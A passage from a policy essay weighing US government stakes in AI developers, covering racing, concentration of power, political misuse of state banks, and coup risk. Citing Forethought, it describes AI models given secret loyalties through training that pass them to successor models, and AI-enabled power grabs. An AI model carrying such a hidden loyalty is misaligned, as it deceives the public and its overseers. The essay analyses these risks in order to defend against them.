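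Most of these features don't depend on public ownership. Congress could require private developers to write safety cases, protect dissent and give staff the power to stop a training run. The White House accord already includes some similar checks but doesn't make them compulsory.

### Would one project slow the race?

A single project's main safety advantage may be that American companies would stop racing each other. Each developer now has to worry that if it delays a model for more testing, its competitors won't delay theirs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A central project could use one set of thresholds for pausing, without worrying that a domestic competitor would get ahead.

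Suppose the three leading American developers are a month apart, and the best Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. The leader can pause for one month before another company catches up. If the government merges all three, the project can pause for almost six months. China might respond with a national project and close half the gap, but that would still leave three months. The merger would leave less time for caution only if the Chinese response cut the lead to under a month, for example because spies stole the weights.

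The arithmetic favours a single project only if officials would use the time for safety work. Anthropic would lose customers if OpenAI overtook it, but a president might think that falling behind China would endanger the United States, and might refuse to use even a week of a six-month lead for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that fear of adversaries could lead a project to accept some risk of catastrophe when its safety tests are inconclusive. Military or intelligence control, which participants in the IAPS workshop thought almost as likely as not, could add to this fear because people in those services would be especially alert to China's actions.

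A national project could also frighten other governments more than several companies would. China may not believe that the United States would stop at a commercial advantage, and might threaten sabotage or military action as the project neared AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race and negotiate if they find they can't build AGI safely.

Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks would be safer and less adversarial than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, absorb other projects later, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. That may be too slow, and China would be outside the partnership in its most dangerous early stages.

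American stakes in AI developers could make allies less willing to join. Quartz draws a comparison with Huawei, the telecoms company that Washington accused of being too close to the Chinese government to trust. Allies might have the same concern about OpenAI if the United States owned part of it. Otherwise, a passive 5 percent stake in each developer would have little effect on racing, because the companies would still compete for customers and Beijing would have no new national project to respond to.

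## What would each path mean for the concentration of power?

A company that built AGI could earn a lot of money from it, and its executives would decide who else could use it. A government that directed the same system would also have police, courts and an army. The concentration of power would depend on who could give the AI orders and how many other people could stop them.

| Path | Who could direct the most capable AI | Who could stop them |
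|---|---|---|
| Standing stake | The developer's executives | Directors, competitors, regulators and courts |
| Rescue | Managers whom officials choose or approve | Congress, by withholding money, and any competitor that survives |
| Stepwise buyout | The executives at first, then the officials who control the state's votes | Private shareholders until the state has a majority, then mainly Congress and the courts |
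| Emergency takeover | The president and a few appointees | Courts and Congress, perhaps months later, and staff who refuse to cooperate |
| Input monopoly | The developers that receive chips | The agency that allocates the chips |

A passive stake changes little in this table, while an emergency takeover changes nearly everything at once. Under an input monopoly, several companies could still train models, but one agency could stop them all from doing so.

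### Could public ownership restrain a few executives?

Voters can't dismiss the head of OpenAI or Google. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared leaving AI to corporations, and argue that the market then turned both into the kind of company they had feared. They think Congress could use public ownership to make the leading models open, keep advertisers out and require properly licensed training data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

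Public ownership could also spread income. If AI did most paid work, its owners would collect much of what people now earn as wages, and a public shareholding would return some of that money to everyone. But people who lived on this dividend would depend on whoever set its size, and they would lack the bargaining power that workers get from being able to strike.

This case is strongest when control doesn't rest with one elected person. Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public shareholding, say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did little to justify the Intel stake beyond mentioning national security and a better return for taxpayers. Congress never voted on the stake. Presidential elections come only every four years, which is a long time in AI. If only the president's appointees decide how to use the shares, public ownership moves power from a few executives to a few officials.

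A small stake might even strengthen the executives. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the Intel deal as "corporate capture", which entrenches an established company and weakens the state's ability to direct the economy. The 5 percent plan for AI developers carries a similar risk, because the government would own part of every leading developer but none of their future competitors, giving it a financial reason to write rules that keep newcomers out.

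### What could a president do with the shares?

The opposing case is that a government shareholder has powers that other shareholders lack. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article on the Intel deal, illustrates this with an invented company, ChemCo, whose largest shareholder is the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, learns that ChemCo may have hidden evidence that its cleaning product causes cancer. The president is running for re-election and has boasted about the investment. He threatens to fire the SEC's chairman unless he ends the investigation, and the chairman ends it.

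In this story, the government regulates ChemCo and profits from its success, and the government's leader wants to win an election. The article argues that this combination has become more dangerous because the Supreme Court has moved towards giving presidents full control over agencies such as the SEC, which Congress had tried to shield from them. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for stock market listings in June 2026, so the SEC may soon check what they tell investors about the dangers of their models.

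For most AI oversight, though, a president doesn't need that change in the law. The Commerce Department, which suspended Claude Fable 5, has always answered to the president. The president can therefore already interfere, and a stake would add another motive to do so.

The way the administration acquires its stakes also matters. A deal with one company depends on what officials want from that company and what it needs from them, whereas a tax or a safety law applies to every company that meets its terms and can be read in advance. Trump described the method after the Intel purchase: "People come in and they need something." According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, the administration relies on laws that earlier governments used for grants, loans and subsidies, and it has disclosed few details of how it structures its deals.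 A developer negotiating with Commerce therefore can't easily tell whether a competitor got better terms, or what the competitor promised in return.

Critics from different political camps object to this discretion. *The Point of Government Equity Stakes Is Personalism* (Hancox-Li, 2026) calls the policy "the rule of men rather than of laws". *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?* (Lincicome, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, says that politicized business decisions, preferential treatment, coercion and corruption are already appearing.

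Officials pressured Intel and Anthropic when the government owned no shares in either, so coercion doesn't depend on owning a stake. But a stake could make favouritism easier to defend, because officials could describe a contract with a part-owned company as protecting the taxpayer's investment.

### State banks and elections

The US government's stakes in companies are too recent to show how often politicians misuse them, but economists have measured the political use of state holdings in banks. *Politicians and banks* (Dinç, 2005) compared state-owned and private banks in 36 countries between 1994 and 2000. It started with the ten largest banks in each country and counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20 percent of it.

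State banks may differ from private ones in many ways unrelated to politics, such as being less efficient or lending to riskier industries. Dinç therefore looked at how the difference between the two groups changed in years when a country elected its head of government. This cancels out permanent differences between the banks, as well as booms or recessions that affected both groups equally.

Dinç found that state banks in 19 emerging markets increased their lending in election years relative to private banks. At each election, each state bank's extra lending came to about 11 percent of its total loans, or 0.5 percent of the median country's GDP. There was no similar effect in the year before or after. The result held after accounting for growth, inflation, exchange rates and government deficits, but it lost statistical significance in two alternative samples of banks.

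Part of the gap came from slower loan growth at private banks. In the main estimate, loan growth at private banks fell by about 3 percent of their assets in election years, while at state banks it rose by about 2.4 percent. Dinç had no data on individual loans, so the study can't show who received the money. The Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) provides some evidence on this from Turkey. It reports that state-owned banks' lending to companies followed different election cycles in provinces with different political loyalties.

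Dinç found no election effect on state bank lending in 17 developed economies, and measures of institutional quality didn't explain the difference from emerging markets. Dinç suggested that many state banks in rich countries belong to local governments, which care more about local elections than national ones. German savings banks fit that explanation, since their lending rises by about 2 percent before local elections. Good institutions seem to reduce political lending but not eliminate it.

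The United States wasn't in the main comparison, because the government owned none of its ten largest banks. The government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel would fall below Dinç's 20 percent threshold. The 50 percent stake in Senator Sanders's bill, which includes votes and board seats, would be far above it.

Dinç gives reasons to expect more political interference at banks than at other state companies, and most of these reasons also apply to AI developers. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a loan is sound, the cost of a bad loan appears years later, and a bank can send money into any part of the economy. Outsiders also can't easily tell why a developer changed a model's behaviour, and a developer's customers work in almost every industry. A state-owned developer could cut its prices or announce a new data centre just before an election, and officials could give a commercial reason for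 either.

### Who would be left to refuse?

A government that offers cheap loans before an election gains an unfair advantage, but voters can still remove it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take power in a way that nobody could later undo.

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs help from soldiers, police, civil servants and technicians. Some will refuse, and others will warn the courts or the press. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 percent.

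The real numbers would depend on how much people influence each other. A frightened workforce might stay silent, or one resignation might encourage many more. But replacing staff with AI removes potential objectors even if the remaining employees are as honest as before.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** If AI systems replace soldiers and officials and obey whoever is in charge, the leader no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.
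- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody with enough access to training could make a model appear to serve the public while it secretly serves that person. A model that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These dangers don't depend on who owns the developer. A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model that the military later buys. Government inspectors with full access to the training process might discover it, which is a good reason to give the state more information about private developers.

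A government-led project would make the first and third dangers worse if a president controlled it, because the president already commands the armed forces and would also decide who could use the best model. An emergency takeover is the riskiest path in this respect, because it would happen quickly, probably in secret, and at a time when objecting could look disloyal. A project that already relied on automated research would also employ fewer people who understood what it was doing.

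Whistleblowers could provide some protection. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes changing the law so that staff at a government project need only a "reasonable belief" that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. The project would also prepare a plan for an attempted power grab from inside. But reports of dangerous abilities would go to the project's board and to chosen officials in the executive branch. If those officials were behind the attempt, staff would need a separate route to Congress or a court.

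### One project or several?

If the United States had several independent AGI projects, somebody who gained control of one would still face the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects into one would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power. The single project would have more resources than its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice a secret loyalty or the incentive to expose it. Customers would also lose bargaining power. Competing developers sell their best models quickly to avoid losing sales, but a single project could keep its best model to itself. The project would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president has time to supervise one project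 in detail but not five.

A government could try to reproduce these benefits inside one project. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or ban the project from political lobbying and from investing in the media. Forethought thinks such rules would be less reliable than real competition because the government could reverse them. A private developer that withholds its best product loses customers to its competitors, but a rule against a single project withholding its best model would have to be enforced by people who may be less powerful than the project by then.

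The case for merging rests mainly on safety. A merger would end the race between American companies and leave fewer chances for someone to build a system that escapes control. Forethought replies that governments can regulate racing between domestic companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The argument that competition improves safety is fairly weak if customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

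Merging projects could make theft either easier or harder. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought notes that a large enough merged project could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate projects would have had.

The number of projects is also a poor measure of the number of independent centres of power. If the government held voting shares and board seats at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the country would still have three developers, but one shareholder could influence all of them. They would be less able to check the president than three private companies would be, although they might still check each other. A 5 percent stake without votes would leave them nearly as independent as they are now.

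Competition might also end without a merger, if one developer automated its research first and pulled so far ahead that the others no longer restrained it much. Public control of that developer could then reduce the concentration of power, provided the officials in charge were themselves accountable.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a third arrangement, in which several governments build AGI together. A president would then need other countries' consent to use the system, so voters at home would not be the only check on presidential power. But the partners would first have to agree on how to share control, which is hard to do quickly, and a country that housed the computers could try to seize them.

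### Can the public have the income without the command?

People who want a dividend and people who fear a powerful president could both accept a stake that pays money but gives the government no power to direct the company. Several designs attempt this, and each blocks different paths.

| Design | What it would block or slow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | A stepwise buyout, because more shares bring no more votes | A rescue on new terms; an emergency takeover |
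| Independent fund with a limit on each holding | A stepwise buyout | A rescue by another agency; an emergency takeover |
| Golden share for named decisions | Use of the share to give orders | Every path, since the state can still buy or seize the rest |
| Approval and oversight by Congress | A buyout or rescue that grows without a vote | An emergency takeover under existing law |
| Expiry date | A standing stake or rescue that becomes permanent | An emergency takeover, and anything officials do before the date |

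**Non-voting shares** are safer than the Intel arrangement, which rests on a promise about voting that Commerce could amend after a change in the law. A company would normally have to change its charter to give non-voting shares a vote. But *The Shareholder President* argues that the government can still influence a company without votes, because it keeps its power to regulate.

**An independent fund** puts managers between politicians and the companies. The LPE Project contrasts the funds of Norway and Singapore, which are based in legislation and subject to oversight, with America's improvised collection of stakes. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund under a mandate from the finance ministry. The fund may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company. It has voted against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, but its stakes are too small to let it run the companies it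 invests in.

Norway's fund also invests only abroad, partly to protect the domestic economy. An American copy would therefore own no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. If Congress dropped that rule so the fund could buy into American developers, the fund's managers would lose some of the distance from domestic politics that makes the Norwegian model attractive.

Alaska's approach may suit AI better. A 1976 amendment to the state's constitution puts at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund, which invests them widely and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska did this without buying the oil companies. Congress could similarly tax AI developers' profits or sales and put the money into a diversified fund, so the public would benefit from AI without the government becoming a shareholder in any developer.

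That wouldn't take politics out of the dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital much better than the payments. A tax would also raise little while developers were losing money, unless it applied to their sales.

**A golden share** with a narrow veto can be stable, as suggested by the British government's long record of not interfering with BAE. In AI, a veto over a sale to a foreign buyer would give a president little extra power at home, but a veto over every model release would give far more, since officials could delay a release until the company agreed to something unrelated. The veto would need to be limited to a short list of decisions, and the government would need to give public reasons each time it used it.

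**Oversight by Congress** has a recent model in the 2008 financial rescue. The oversight panel reported every thirty days, and the law released the money in stages so that Congress could object before the Treasury spent more. Similar rules for AI would make a stepwise buyout hard to carry out quietly. They could also restrict an input monopoly, because the government would need money to buy the chips. But the same law largely prevented judges from reviewing the Treasury's actions, and a Congress controlled by the president's party may not want to object.

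**An expiry date** forces the government to sell its shares or ask Congress for more time. One might have prevented the long government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The law would also need rules for the sale, like those in the Intel contract, or a president could reward an ally with a cheap block of shares. Five years would still be a long time to control an AI developer, so an expiry date works best with non-voting shares.

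An emergency takeover would remain possible under all of these designs, because that power would come from statutes and the president's control of the executive branch. Congress could narrow those statutes and require its own approval before a government project gave anyone exclusive use of a model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing would let Congress, the courts and inspectors general examine the project with AI as capable as the president's.
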